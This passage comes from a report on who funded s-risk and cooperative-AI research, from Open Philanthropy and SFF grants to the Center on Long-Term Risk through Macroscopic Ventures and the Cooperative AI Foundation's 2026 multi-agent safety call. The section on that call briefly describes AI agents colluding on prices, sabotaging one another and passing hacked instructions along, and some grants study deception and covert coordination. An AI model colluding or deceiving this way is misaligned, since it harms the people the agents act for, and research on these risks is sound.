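
The table lists these grants and four others to EAF for unrelated policy work. The dates of the two 2022 grants come from an aggregator, Longterm Wiki's *Effective Altruism Foundation*.

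| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Open Philanthropy | EAF | $1,000,000 over two years | Research and general operations |
| April 2020 | Open Philanthropy | EAF | $15,358 | Research on European development aid |
| October 2020 | Open Philanthropy | EAF | $375,000 | Research and advocacy on European development aid |
| Second half of 2021 | Survival and Flourishing Fund (Tallinn) | CLR, through EAF's American entity | $1,218,000 | General support |
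| January 2022 | Open Philanthropy | EAF | $697,268 | Research and advocacy on European development aid |
| April 2022 | Open Philanthropy, according to Longterm Wiki | EAF | $200,000 | Biosecurity policy in Europe |
| First half of 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund (Tallinn) | CLR | $1,327,000 | General support |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund (Tallinn) | CLR | $200,000 | General support |
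| 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund (Tallinn $207,000, Moskovitz $155,000) | CLR | $362,000 | General support |

Open Philanthropy's five grants to EAF total about $2.29 million, but $1.29 million of that was unrelated to s-risks. By 2020 the researchers had stopped using EAF's name for their own work, so the policy grants presumably paid for a separate project within the same legal entity. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, also lists the $1 million grant, so adding the two databases together counts it twice.

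The grants that supported CLR's own work total about $3.7 million through 2025, or $4.1 million including 2026. That is more than twice what the CLR Fund has given away since 2018. It is unclear how much another donor, Community Foundation Ireland, gave CLR.

### How SFF decides

SFF labelled each of its grants to CLR "general support", which let CLR spend the money as it liked. Its list of grants gives no reasons for them, but its method gives some indication. According to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve evaluators took part that year. For each applicant, they rated how much good further money would do, and they adjusted these ratings as they discussed the applications. Tallinn similarly rated how far he wanted to defer to each evaluator. Software combined the ratings into grants, and Tallinn could make final changes.

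The evaluators worked in three groups. Neither the main group of six nor the three who focused on fairness recommended any money for CLR. The three who focused on freedom recommended $83,000, and the remaining $117,000 came from a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's ratings with equal weight. So several evaluators probably saw some value in CLR, but few ranked it near the top.

One of the six in the main group was Nate Soares, who directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a testimonial for CLR's 2022 appeal, he had said he was glad that "someone on earth is doing CLR's job" but complained about what looked to him like obvious dead ends. SFF does not say how he or any other evaluator rated CLR.

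CLR's share of SFF's money had fallen a lot by then. Its grant was the second largest in the late-2021 round, at about 13 per cent of the money listed, and the fourth largest in the first round of 2023, at about 7 per cent. In 2025 and 2026 it got about 0.6 per cent. The drop didn't come from a lack of money, since the 2025 round was about 1.7 times as large as the first round of 2023, and the 2026 round about three times as large.

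### The guidelines on writing about a bad future

The Effective Altruism Foundation was already working on the careful communication that Open Philanthropy asked for. In its plans for 2020, posted on the EA Forum on 23 December 2019, it said it had worked with Nick Beckstead on guidelines for discussing the far future. Beckstead was then Open Philanthropy's programme officer for effective altruism and one of the two investigators of the $1 million grant.

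This led to two documents. Beckstead wrote one for people who worry mainly about extinction. Four EAF managers, Jonas Vollmer, Stefan Torges, Lukas Gloor and David Althaus, wrote the other for people who focus on suffering.

Beckstead (2019), in *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, asked writers to go out of their way to mention that humanity might survive and still have a bad future, for example because of conflict between AI systems. They should say when an argument assumes that future lives will be good on average, since suffering-focused readers might reject that assumption. Where appropriate, they should also discuss ways to prevent astronomical harm. Beckstead printed that request in bold because it was especially important to EAF. He also told writers to put truth ahead of cooperation when the two conflicted, and not to cite work they thought undeserving.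 Open Philanthropy, the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the philosophers Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord all endorsed the document.

Simon Knutsson, a doctoral student in philosophy and former researcher at the Foundational Research Institute, quoted long passages from the 10 September 2019 version of EAF's document in an essay that October. According to Knutsson (2019), the managers warned that people with a certain combination of beliefs, including that the future will probably contain more bad than good, are particularly likely to do harm. The managers wanted fewer people to hold the whole combination, so they recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall".

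The fear behind this was presumably that someone who expects a terrible future might try to end humanity to prevent it. Both documents firmly opposed violence in the name of doing good.

Authors who still wanted to discuss the underlying question were to go "beyond academic norms" and include some of the best arguments against their own view. EAF suggested works they could cite, including Beckstead's dissertation. The advice applied to blogs, social media, talks and scholarly publications. Knutsson understood it to bind anyone EAF employed or funded, which would include researchers with grants from its small fund. The guidelines would have discouraged texts like Brian Tomasik's essay, which estimates that space colonisation would probably cause more suffering than it prevents.

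#### Knutsson's criticism

Knutsson thought the arrangement corrupted research. A funder's employee who had defended the enormous value of the future was working with a grantee on rules that discouraged the opposite view, and neither organisation had told the public. His account includes several incidents from July 2019 and the weeks after:

- Someone told him, in essence, that he could probably get funding in future if he followed the guidelines.
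- Torges asked whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of *The World Destruction Argument*, a paper that a journal had already accepted. Torges dropped the matter when he refused.
- Vollmer told him that he might have discouraged a forum user from posting about the paper under a "world destruction" heading.
- A conversation with an EAF manager left him with the impression that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant if EAF had not written its guidelines.

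Knutsson asked EAF to remove him from the institute's website, then questioned both EAF and Open Philanthropy. By his account, Open Philanthropy had nothing to add to its grant page, and Torges replied that he could not share more and later that EAF was not interested in discussing the issue with Knutsson. Knutsson did not print the replies because neither side had given permission.

#### The replies

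In December, EAF published and defended the guidelines in the discussion under its plans. It argued that under both documents, writers should represent their views honestly while mentioning moral uncertainty and the other side's main arguments. It also argued that balanced writing would persuade more people in effective altruism than one-sided writing. Most of the people EAF had consulted were in favour, and it promised to reassess the guidelines at the end of 2020 and drop them if they worked badly.

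One commenter called the trade lopsided. They argued that people who weigh happiness and suffering equally already have a reason to care about s-risks and so give up little by mentioning them, whereas suffering-focused writers had to weaken the case for their own moral view. EAF disagreed, and the commenter accepted that the deal might be fair. A harsher critic of Knutsson, commenting on the forum post *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them*, found it very reasonable to ask people not to encourage ending the world. This critic also objected that Knutsson had given those he accused no right of reply. That objection is partly fair, because Knutsson had criticised the guidelines to EAF's managers in July but did not send Open Philanthropy his questions until two weeks after his essay came out.

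EAF announced Beckstead's involvement, so that is not in dispute. The claim that the money depended on the guidelines rests on Knutsson's memory of one conversation, and he had a personal stake because EAF staff had tried to change how people presented his paper. But Open Philanthropy's grant entry supports part of what he suspected. The funder said it wanted to change how EAF and similar groups approached the long-term future, and it gave careful communication as a reason for its hesitation. Whether or not there was a formal condition, EAF must have known what Open Philanthropy wanted.

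EAF wrote that feedback over the previous four years had already led it to do less public moral advocacy and more research on s-risks. In May 2019, two months before the grant, 21 researchers from organizations including DeepMind, OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute attended its workshop on preventing the worst outcomes from AI. EAF hoped the guidelines would bring more outside experts to its research and more attention to s-risks in popular writing on effective altruism.

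EAF gained more from the endorsement of the movement's largest funder than from the money, since its reserves were already comfortable and such an endorsement was much harder to get.

### The 2023 shortfall

Four years later, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) did need the money. Around the end of 2022, it told supporters that "recent events" had caused a short-term funding shortfall. It had cut its planned 2023 budget by 30 per cent and staff had volunteered for pay cuts, but it still had only enough money to keep going for six months.

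CLR didn't say which events it meant, but the most likely is the collapse of FTX that November, which froze part of Polaris Ventures' money. Polaris co-founder Ruairi Donnelly by then also chaired CLR's board. But Polaris still had access to perhaps $120 million, enough to run CLR for decades. If it gave CLR less that winter, it was probably because of uncertainty or because it could not sell assets quickly. Other donors with crypto fortunes may also have cut back.

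CLR set three targets:

| Target | Amount | Months of runway | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | $750,000 | 9 | Time to seek a grant from a large institution in early 2023 |
| Main | $2,170,000 | 12 | Reversing some of the cuts |
| Stretch | $3,180,000 | 15 | A slightly larger team |

If $750,000 covered three more months at the reduced budget, CLR was spending about $250,000 a month and had about $1.5 million left. Its budget before the 30 per cent cut would then have been about $4.3 million a year. Meeting the main target would have given CLR $3.67 million for twelve months, enough to reverse about half of the cut. Even the reduced budget of $3 million a year was well above the $1.83 million CLR had planned to spend in 2021.

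A reader of the appeal asked whether a $1,000 gift would be wasted if CLR missed its targets. CLR answered that this could happen only if it became insolvent in the short term, which it thought very unlikely. It said that if it missed its minimal target, it might have to shrink, or shrink sooner, but the money would still help.

It is unclear how much the appeal raised, but CLR did get the kind of grant it had wanted time to look for. In the first round of 2023 it received $1,327,000 from Tallinn through SFF, which was $577,000 more than its minimal target and 61 per cent of its main one. On the reduced budget of $250,000 a month, the grant would last a little over five months. With its reserves, CLR had enough for about eleven months, not counting other donations.

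It survived and was still taking on research fellows in 2024. It might have survived without Tallinn's money, since it had other donors and could have cut further, but it would probably have had to dismiss researchers.

### The small donors

CLR's appeal of late 2020 is the best evidence of what ordinary supporters gave. The Center on Long-Term Risk asked for $550,000, marked the appeal "successfully completed" and listed 28 gifts:

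| Currency | Gifts | Sum | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss francs | 10 | 72,848.78 | 82,300 |
| US dollars | 9 | 49,125.77 | 49,100 |
| Euros | 8 | 8,271 | 10,100 |
| Pounds | 1 | 30 | 40 |
| All | 28 | | About 141,600 |

The conversion uses approximate end-of-2020 rates of $1.13 per franc, $1.22 per euro and $1.36 per pound. The listed gifts cover about 26 per cent of the goal. Roughly $410,000 must have come from unlisted donors, unless "completed" means only that the appeal had ended. Some supporters may have given by bank transfer or through EA Funds, which CLR recommended to donors in the United States and Britain.

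Even among these 28 gifts, the six largest, between about $11,000 and $28,000 each, made up 81 per cent of the total. The 17 gifts below $1,000 came to about $3,100 together, or 2 per cent. Two years earlier, EAF had disclosed a similar dependence on a few donors.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) used to list supporters who had pledged a share of their income before institutions when describing its funding. The current description refers simply to individual donors and lists Macroscopic Ventures first among the institutional ones. The order may not reflect how much each gave. An individual donor could give $20 a month or $300,000 a year, so it is hard to tell from the wording how broad CLR's support was.

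Small donors struggled to judge CLR's work. CLR thinks drawing attention to s-risks could be harmful, so it leaves much of its research unpublished, and it admitted that this made an informative public review difficult. Its 2022 appeal relied partly on testimonials from people who knew the work well, including Soares and a research analyst at Open Philanthropy. Grants from Open Philanthropy and SFF probably also helped donors judge CLR, because they showed that evaluators outside its circle had reviewed it and decided to fund it.

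### Funging

A gift to CLR may have added less to its budget than the donor expected. Funging happens when one donor's gift leads another to give less to the same recipient. If a donor gives an amount *g*, and others respond by cutting their own gifts to CLR by a fraction *f* of it, CLR gains

*g* × (1 − *f*)

and the others have *f* × *g* left to spend elsewhere. How much this bothers the first donor depends on where that money goes. If the donor thinks a dollar spent there does *v* times as much good as a dollar at CLR, the gift is worth

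*g* × (1 − *f* + *f* × *v*)

in CLR dollars.

In a hypothetical example, a large funder waits until everyone else has given, then pays 60 per cent of whatever is still missing from the $2.17 million target. If nobody else gives, it pays $1,302,000, which happens to be close to what SFF recommended. If somebody gives $100,000, the gap shrinks to $2,070,000, the large funder pays $1,242,000, and CLR receives $1,342,000 in total. The $100,000 gift has raised CLR's total by $40,000, so *f* is 0.6.

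The funder keeps $60,000. If it would spend this on preventing pandemics, a donor who thinks that work is half as valuable as CLR's should value the gift at $70,000, and one who cares only about s-risks should value it at $40,000. If the funder had instead promised to top CLR up to exactly $2.17 million, *f* would be 1 and CLR would gain nothing from the gift.

Nobody has published an estimate of *f* for CLR. Open Philanthropy fixed its two-year grant in advance, so small gifts during those years are very unlikely to have reduced it. SFF is more likely to have given less in response to small gifts, because its evaluators rate how useful the next dollar would be, and this usually falls as an applicant's bank balance rises. A $1,000 gift to CLR at the end of 2022 may therefore have reduced what Tallinn gave a few months later.

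Open Philanthropy's grant may also have led the Effective Altruism Foundation to ask donors for less. The foundation had aimed to raise $400,000 by the end of 2018. A year later, with Open Philanthropy's money coming in, its main target was $185,000. But it had about $600,000 in its small-grants fund that it hadn't managed to spend, so the grant may not be the only reason for the lower target.

Matching has the opposite effect. In 2025 SFF offered some applicants pledges that would pay out only if other people gave, at rates such as one dollar for each dollar given. At that rate *f* is −1, and a $100 gift brings the charity $200 until the pledge runs out. CLR's $200,000 had no such condition, so its supporters couldn't multiply their gifts this way.

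Funging matters more between large funders. In late 2021, Tallinn's grant of $1,218,000 equalled two thirds of CLR's budget for that year. The Basel foundation, whose grantmaking CLR advised, reported about $550 million and could easily have paid the same sum. If it would have done so, Tallinn's grant gave CLR no extra money and left the foundation with $1.2 million more for other projects, such as cooperative AI.

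But CLR did gain some independence. It had a large funder whose money did not come from FTT and whose evaluators had no obligations to the Basel foundation's board, and within two years it needed such a funder. That protection has since weakened. SFF's $200,000 in 2025 would have lasted less than a month at CLR's reduced 2023 spending rate, so nearly all of CLR's budget must now come from other donors.

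## Macroscopic Ventures and the wider pool of funders, 2024–2026

The largest of those other donors is probably the Basel foundation, now called Macroscopic Ventures. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) updated its list of funders in October 2026 but gave no amounts, and some of the institutions on it may have stopped giving years ago. The only Open Philanthropy grant known to have supported CLR's research dates from 2019. Community Foundation Ireland may be passing on a private person's gift, as community foundations often do. That leaves individual supporters and Macroscopic, which shares CLR's moral outlook and can easily afford to fund its budget.

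### A third name

The foundation changed its name from Polaris Ventures to Macroscopic Ventures some time between mid-2024 and March 2025. It was still Polaris in late May 2024, when New York University thanked it for a gift. Washington Square News (2024), the university's student newspaper, used the old name on 19 September, but may have copied it from an older press release, so the change could have come slightly before then. By 26 March 2025, the EA Forum's *Anthropic* entry included the phrase "now Macroscopic Ventures". It is unclear why the foundation changed its name again.

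The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) now credits Macroscopic with the $15 million commitment, although the funder had a different name in 2021. Anyone who adds up grants from several databases could count the same money three times, once under each of the funder's names.

Daniel Kestenholz was on the foundation's board in 2021 and had become its chief operating officer by 2025. Jesse Clifton, who wrote CLR's research agenda, works at the foundation as a grantmaking officer. It had a team of 14 by 2026.

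Macroscopic Ventures states its values more openly in its job advertisements than in most of its other public texts. In its 2025 *Operations Manager* posting, the foundation asked for people who share its "suffering-focused ethics and longtermism". Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a moral priority. The job involved managing grants and investments, not choosing them. If the foundation wanted even its operations manager to hold these views, it very likely wants the same of the people who pick the grantees.

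### What it now pays for

In late 2023, the EA Forum described the foundation's interests mostly as academic fields: AI, decision theory, game theory, research on priorities, population ethics, and peace and conflict studies. By April 2026, the EA Forum entry listed aims instead. The foundation wanted to reduce conflict, for which cooperative AI is one remedy, and catastrophic misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people. It also wanted to improve AI welfare, which concerns whether AI systems can be harmed and how to treat them if so.

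These aims closely match Tobias Baumann's distinction between agential and incidental s-risks. Work on conflict and on malevolent people addresses deliberate harm, and work on AI welfare addresses suffering that is only a by-product. A donor who started from Baumann's distinction could have chosen the same areas, though the foundation may not have chosen them this way.

The interest in malevolence also has a source inside the circle. David Althaus, vice-president of the foundation in its early years, wrote an essay on the subject with Baumann in April 2020. The EA Forum entry gives two ways of acting on it:

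- Compute governance means controlling who can get the chips and data centres that powerful AI needs. A dictator who can't buy enough chips can't train such a system.
- Information security means protecting finished systems from theft. Without it, the dictator could steal a model that someone else had trained.

Either measure would also hinder ordinary criminals and hostile armies, so donors with no special concern for suffering have reasons to pay for the same work.

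Macroscopic Ventures also listed AI governance and policy in its 2026 advertisement for a finance and compliance manager, along with animal welfare, which the forum's summary does not mention. Animals were among the circle's first causes, but it is hard to see how animals alive today fit the purpose in the foundation's early register entry, which concerned future generations. The clause used the word "mainly" in describing how the association would pursue that purpose, so the board had some latitude, and the board may have changed the wording since.

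### From $10 million to a possible $100 million

The foundation's published figures suggest rapid growth, but they measure different things.

| Year | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $10 million | Grants | Granted AI |
| 2025 | $30 million | Planned grants and investments together | Macroscopic Ventures |
| 2025 | About $30 million | Grants actually made | EA Forum |
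| 2026 | Up to $100 million | Grants and investments together | Macroscopic Ventures |

Granted AI, the commercial directory, is the weakest of these sources. It describes the $100 million as planned grants, but Macroscopic's own figure includes investments, which may be returned with a profit. If half of the $100 million were invested in companies, the foundation would be giving away $50 million.

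The two figures for 2025 are also hard to reconcile. Macroscopic may have spent its whole allocation on grants or exceeded its plan, or the forum's editor may have mistaken the combined budget for the grant total. In that last case, the foundation gave away less than $30 million.

Cooperative AI has probably become a smaller share of this spending, even if its funding hasn't fallen. CAIF recorded about $3 million of income in 2024, nearly all of it from the foundation, which would be about 30 per cent of that year's grants if Granted AI's total is right. The foundation's four-year commitment to CAIF averages $2.85 million a year, less than 10 per cent of $30 million. These percentages cover only CAIF. Macroscopic could also be paying others to study cooperation between AI systems, and Clifton would be well placed to find them.

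### Where the growth may have come from

In February 2023 the foundation reportedly had about $150 million, including roughly $30 million stuck on FTX. Its plans for 2025 and 2026 come to as much as $130 million, and it expects to deploy "significantly more" in the years after that. Even full repayment from FTX would explain only a small part of this, so the foundation must have become much richer, found new donors, or decided to put most of the money into investments it can later sell.

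The most likely explanation is the shares Macroscopic bought in Anthropic's first two funding rounds. Neither of its job advertisements nor the EA Forum entry gives a value for them. KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, a Reuters list published on 26 October 2026 as Anthropic was going public, puts the company's value at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September. It then rose to $380 billion and, in the most recent private round, $965 billion.

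Those numbers aren't enough to calculate the value of Macroscopic's shares, because nobody has published how many it bought or whether it sold any. Growth in the company's total value also overstates what early investors gained, since a company issues new shares when it raises money. If an investor owns 1 per cent of a company worth 100, and the company sells 25 worth of new shares to other people, the company is then worth 125, but the investor owns 0.8 per cent of it, which is still worth 1.

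Reuters's list of key investors includes two other participants in the 2021 round, Jaan Tallinn and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, but not Macroscopic. The list isn't exhaustive, so the omission doesn't show that Macroscopic has sold its stake.

If the foundation kept most of its shares, its giving would depend heavily on one AI company, as it once depended on FTX's token. The stock market listing should make those shares easier to sell, though early shareholders often have to wait some months. An AI boom would give the foundation more to spend on the dangers of AI, and a crash would cut its grants, perhaps while the dangers remained. Its 2025 operations manager was supposed to set up systems for monitoring financial risk, and by 2026 it also wanted someone to handle "novel regulatory questions around AI-related investments".

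### An endowment in New York and a grant for legal research

The clearest example of the wider remit came in May 2024, when the foundation, then still called Polaris, gave $1 million to a new $6 million endowment for New York University's Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program, according to *Announcing a $6,000,000 endowment for NYU Mind, Ethics, and Policy* (Fogel, 2024). The Navigation Fund, a nonprofit that funds work on AI safety and animal welfare, gave the other $5 million. The programme had started in autumn 2022, and the endowment made it a permanent centre.

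The centre studies which animals and AI systems are conscious or can feel, and what moral, legal and political status they should have. This work is only distantly related to bargaining between AI systems, but it bears on whether digital minds can suffer, the factual premise that critics of s-risk research find easiest to doubt. The centre could also find that such systems feel nothing, which a donor worried about s-risks would want to know too.

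Universities commonly spend 4 to 5 per cent of an endowment each year. At that rate, $6 million provides $240,000 to $300,000 a year, enough for a few salaries. Polaris's $1 million share provides $40,000 to $50,000 of that. This is a modest sum, but it should continue indefinitely, and a donor who loses interest cannot withdraw it. CAIF receives far more each year but has no such guarantee.

Polaris also stated a broader aim than CAIF, which had started with a promise to benefit "all of humanity". Washington Square News quoted Polaris's aim as building "compassion for all sentient beings", which includes animals and any machine that can feel. The university's programme already studied non-human minds, so Polaris did not need to limit its stated aim to humans.

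Much less is known about the foundation's support for the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank that works on legal questions raised by AI. The EA Forum lists it as a past grantee but gives no sum or date. Legal research could serve the plan to keep AI away from malevolent people, because a government needs legal authority to restrict chips or inspect AI companies. It is unclear whether Macroscopic funded that kind of research or supported the institute as a whole.

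The foundation probably already had some interest in policy. The forum also links its entry to an October 2021 announcement by the Centre for the Governance of AI, where CAIF's first chair, Allan Dafoe, had worked. The link suggests, but doesn't prove, that the foundation helped pay for the centre's relaunch as an independent organisation. If so, its giving had gone beyond CLR's technical agenda within months of the promise to CAIF.

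### The joint call of June 2026

CAIF had been funded almost entirely by the foundation's instalments. On 11 June 2026 it announced a research fund with three partners, its first large project with money from outside the circle. The partners were Schmidt Sciences, a science philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, Google DeepMind, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, was also supporting the fund. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offers "up to $10m", so the total could be lower than the title suggests.

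Researchers anywhere in the world could apply, with or without a university post, for projects lasting one to two years. They chose between two tiers, one for budgets up to $300,000 and one for budgets from $300,000 to $1 million. The whole sum would pay for 10 projects at $1 million each or 33 at $300,000 each. By the end of 2024, CAIF had awarded about $3.9 million in total.

#### The risks

The call is about how AI agents, programs that act for someone with little supervision, interact with agents acting for other people. Today, a team of agents usually works for a single company. But if one firm's purchasing agent negotiates with another firm's sales agent on a shared marketplace, nobody controls both. Each agent might be safe when tested alone, yet the two might cause harm when they interact. Stefan Torges made the same point in 2021 about much more powerful systems.

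According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, three papers inspired the call. One is CAIF's own 2025 report on multi-agent risks, whose lead author, Lewis Hammond, is CAIF's research director and put his name to the June announcement. The call takes five dangers from it, given here with invented examples:

- collusion, as when several shops' pricing agents settle on high prices that none of the shops asked for;
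- conflict, as when two companies' agents sabotage each other over a contract;
- destabilising dynamics, as when trading programs react to each other's sales and a price collapses within minutes;
- emergent agency, as when a large group of agents pursues an aim that no single member has;
- new security weaknesses, as when one hacked agent passes harmful instructions to the next.

Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety* starts from the possibility that human-level AI will arrive as a network of many weaker systems, each with its own tools, data and memory. Together they might do what none of them could do alone. Safety tests that examine one model at a time would then miss the most capable system, which is the network.

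ARIA's programme document, *Scaling Trust*, is more hopeful. It argues that agents need ways to make huge numbers of secure contracts directly with each other. People and companies could then cooperate while staying independent, instead of relying on a few powerful intermediaries.

Such contracts would make it easier for agents to bind themselves, which again raises Clifton's worry about threats. A good application would therefore have to explain how its contracts could enforce payments without enforcing blackmail. That problem would fit naturally into one of the call's four research areas, stress-testing the protocols that agents use for identity, reputation and commitment.

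The remaining areas are more general. Applicants could build realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces, or study how networks of agents gain abilities and how they fail. They could also look for ways to monitor agents already in use. For a donor who cares only about s-risks, the work on conflict and commitment would be directly relevant, while much of the rest would be useful mainly for showing how groups of AI systems behave.

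#### Whether companies would do the work anyway

CAIF and its partners expect "market forces" to deal with some of these problems and want the fund to cover the others. A company has a strong reason to fix an agent that loses customers' money, but much less reason to study a crash that starts with the agents of fifty companies, since it would pay for all the research and get a small part of the benefit.

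This is a good reason for charities to pay, and arguably an even better one for Google, which sells AI systems and will profit if people trust them. Google's involvement is also useful because outside researchers rarely know as much as a developer about how agents behave in use. A critic might still worry that researchers who hope for a second grant will be slow to blame Google's products. CAIF has also had close links to DeepMind from the beginning.

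#### Who pays

CAIF and its partners announced a single total without saying how much each would contribute. Schmidt Sciences runs the operations, and the word "supported" suggests that Google.org is giving money.

According to its accounts, CAIF had £2.72 million in reserves at the end of 2024 and could expect at most £4.6 million more from the foundation by the end of 2026. At $1.27 to the pound, the total is $9.3 million, which is less than the fund's maximum even before two years of salaries and other grants. Unless CAIF has found a large new donor, its partners must be supplying much of the money, and probably most of it.

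Any money CAIF contributes will probably come from Macroscopic, while the partners' share is new money for the field. But if Schmidt Sciences also pays the winners directly, its money will not pass through CAIF's accounts, and CAIF will depend on Macroscopic for its own costs as much as before.

The partnership also reunites some early investors in Anthropic. Eric Schmidt and the Basel foundation both bought shares in its 2021 funding round, and KSL reports that Google later committed up to $40 billion to the company. All three therefore have, or have had, a financial interest in one of the companies whose agents the researchers will probably study.

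Applications closed in early August, and the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) planned to notify applicants of its final decisions in autumn 2026. In 2024, CAIF had more money than suitable applications to fund, so money may not be the main constraint. The four defined research areas should help applicants see what CAIF is looking for, and better-known partners may attract stronger teams.

### German funders

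None of the partners in the 2026 call is German. The Berlin technology investor Jan Beckers has a foundation, the Global Technology Risk Foundation, that funds AI safety work on auditing and evaluating language models, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and global AI governance. Cooperative AI isn't among these areas, and no grant for it from the foundation has come to light. The foundation's interest in evaluation could lead it there, since testing one agent's behaviour may lead to testing several together.

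German supporters have probably continued to give to CLR privately, but CLR's recent funding list doesn't identify individuals. Even the euro gifts on its 2020 list could have come from anywhere in the euro area.

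## How far the donors shaped what was studied

By 2026 Google, a British government agency and an American science philanthropy were helping to fund research on how AI agents deal with each other. There is a good case for crediting the Swiss and German donors with this. They paid people to think about threats and failed bargains between AI systems at a time when universities did hardly any research on s-risks, as the organisers of the small-grants fund wrote in 2018. Those people wrote a research agenda, the donors paid for a lab and a charity, and doctoral students can now specialise in the subject.

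There is an equally good case that the donors joined a field others were already building. DeepMind employed seven of the eight researchers behind *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. Companies were also going to sell agents that trade and negotiate, so someone would have needed this research even if nobody had worried about s-risks.

### What existed before the money

The general programme came before the donors' money. Dafoe and his co-authors had a draft in August 2019. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) dates the first Cooperative AI workshop to the NeurIPS conference in 2020, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR) promised its $15 million the following May. In *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*, CAIF says that two papers launched the field and that Graepel was an author of both. These are presumably *Open Problems* and the *Nature* commentary that announced the money.

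However, in May 2019, three months before Dafoe's draft, researchers from DeepMind and other institutions attended the Effective Altruism Foundation's workshop on preventing the worst outcomes from AI. It is unclear whether any of the eight authors attended, or whether they already had the idea by then.

Several of CAIF's grants also extended work that was already under way. Its 2023 contest used Melting Pot, an existing set of test environments for groups of learning agents, and attracted 672 submissions from 117 teams. At Oxford, CAIF paid for the first postdoctoral researcher in Jakob Foerster's new lab. This helped the lab grow faster, though Foerster might well have found the money elsewhere.

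Research on AI conflict uses academic tools that are older than the donors' circle, such as Fearon's explanations of war and Tennenholtz's work on programs that read each other's code. But surrogate goals and some of the ideas behind safe Pareto improvements came from inside the circle. The Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) opened only after CERR and CAIF had promised to fund it. On timing alone, there is a strong case that the donors shaped the research on conflict, but only a weak case that they shaped cooperative AI as a whole.

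### The subjects of CAIF's grants

The Cooperative AI Foundation had published details of 12 grants by December 2024, and it added five in July 2025 (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025). The table sorts all 17 by their published summaries. "Close" grants are mainly about coercion, spite, conflict or catastrophic failure to cooperate. "Mixed" grants include bargaining, commitment or coercion as one topic among several. Amounts are in thousands of dollars, converted at $1.33 per pound for the Oxford grant, $1.27 per pound for the other grants in pounds, $1.08 per euro and 10 Swedish kronor per dollar.

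| Start | Recipient | Subject | Amount | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Carnegie Mellon (FOCAL) | Avoiding catastrophic cooperation failure | 500 | Close |
| 2021 | Oxford | Machine learning with several agents | 221 | General |
| 2023 | MIT | Melting Pot contest, including bargaining and commitment | 134 | Mixed |
| 2023 | University College London | Steering how other agents learn | 13 | General |
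| 2023 | Cornell | Understanding and signalling intentions | 124 | General |
| 2023 | Bonn | How groups learn to cooperate spontaneously | 186 | General |
| 2023 | Washington and Berkeley | Negotiation, deception and coercion in language models | 450 | Mixed |
| 2024 | Harvard | Leaders who commit to a strategy to promote cooperation | 140 | Mixed |
| 2024 | Harvard | Aligning AI with a group of people | 233 | General |
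| 2024 | Stanford | How people judge helping and hindering | 500 | General |
| 2024 | Michigan | Measuring how cooperative agents are | 347 | General |
| 2024 | Washington | How cooperative norms emerge | 294 | General |
| 2024 | New York University | Adapting quickly to new teams | 151 | General |
| 2024 | Harvard | AI support for humanitarian negotiators | 214 | General |
| 2025 | Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) | Spite and other goals concerning other agents | 94 | Close |
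| 2025 | Uppsala | Coercive capabilities | 64 | Close |
| 2025 | Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | Risks to peace from interacting agents | 37 | Close |

Ten of the 17 grants, with 62 per cent of the $3.7 million, went to general work on cooperation. But the result depends heavily on how one counts FOCAL:

| Way of counting | Close | Mixed | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of CAIF grants | 4 | 3 | 10 |
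| CAIF's money, in thousands of dollars | 696 | 724 | 2,282 |
| Share of CAIF's money | 19% | 20% | 62% |
| Share without FOCAL | 6% | 23% | 71% |
| Share with CERR's direct $3 million to FOCAL added | 55% | 11% | 34% |

The Basel foundation itself chose to give $3 million to the lab closest to its own concerns, but most of the money it gave to CAIF went to research that any supporter of cooperative AI might have chosen.

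Sorting grants by their summaries is imprecise. One of the Harvard grants classed as general studies ways to combine many people's preferences, including multiplying their gains instead of adding them. Clifton had warned that agents using different formulas of this kind could end up punishing each other, so this grant also bears on a cause of conflict in his agenda. CAIF's 2023 accounts also record £194,277 for Cornell, about twice the amount on its website, but using the larger figure would lower the share of close grants by less than a percentage point.

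The classification leaves out the doctoral fellowships. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* lists 14 fellows chosen from 240 applicants. One will study how agents coordinate covertly, and another will build a test environment with decoy agents that look for collusion. Both projects address the danger that AI systems cooperate too well with each other, at people's expense.

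The shares may have changed, because the Cooperative AI Foundation had made four other grants in 2025 that it had not yet described that July, and its latest grants list is dated April 2026.

The 2024 round is the best evidence that the donors did not steer CAIF's choices towards s-risks. CAIF funded only three of more than 350 applications in that round, all for general work. These appear to have been the Michigan grant, the $294,000 Washington grant and the grant for humanitarian negotiators, judging by the total in CAIF's *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*. The Michigan and Washington grants were large enough to need approval from the trustees, who then included Ruairi Donnelly, the Basel foundation's co-founder.

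The three grants that started in 2025 are all close to the donors' concerns, but together they are worth only about $196,000. CAIF had narrowed its call by then. Its *Research Grants 2025* (2025) describes the research areas more specifically than before, and according to Granted AI, every application must fit at least one listed area. Clifton joined the board that June. CAIF didn't publish when it approved the three grants, so he may have had no part in them.

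#### The Uppsala grant

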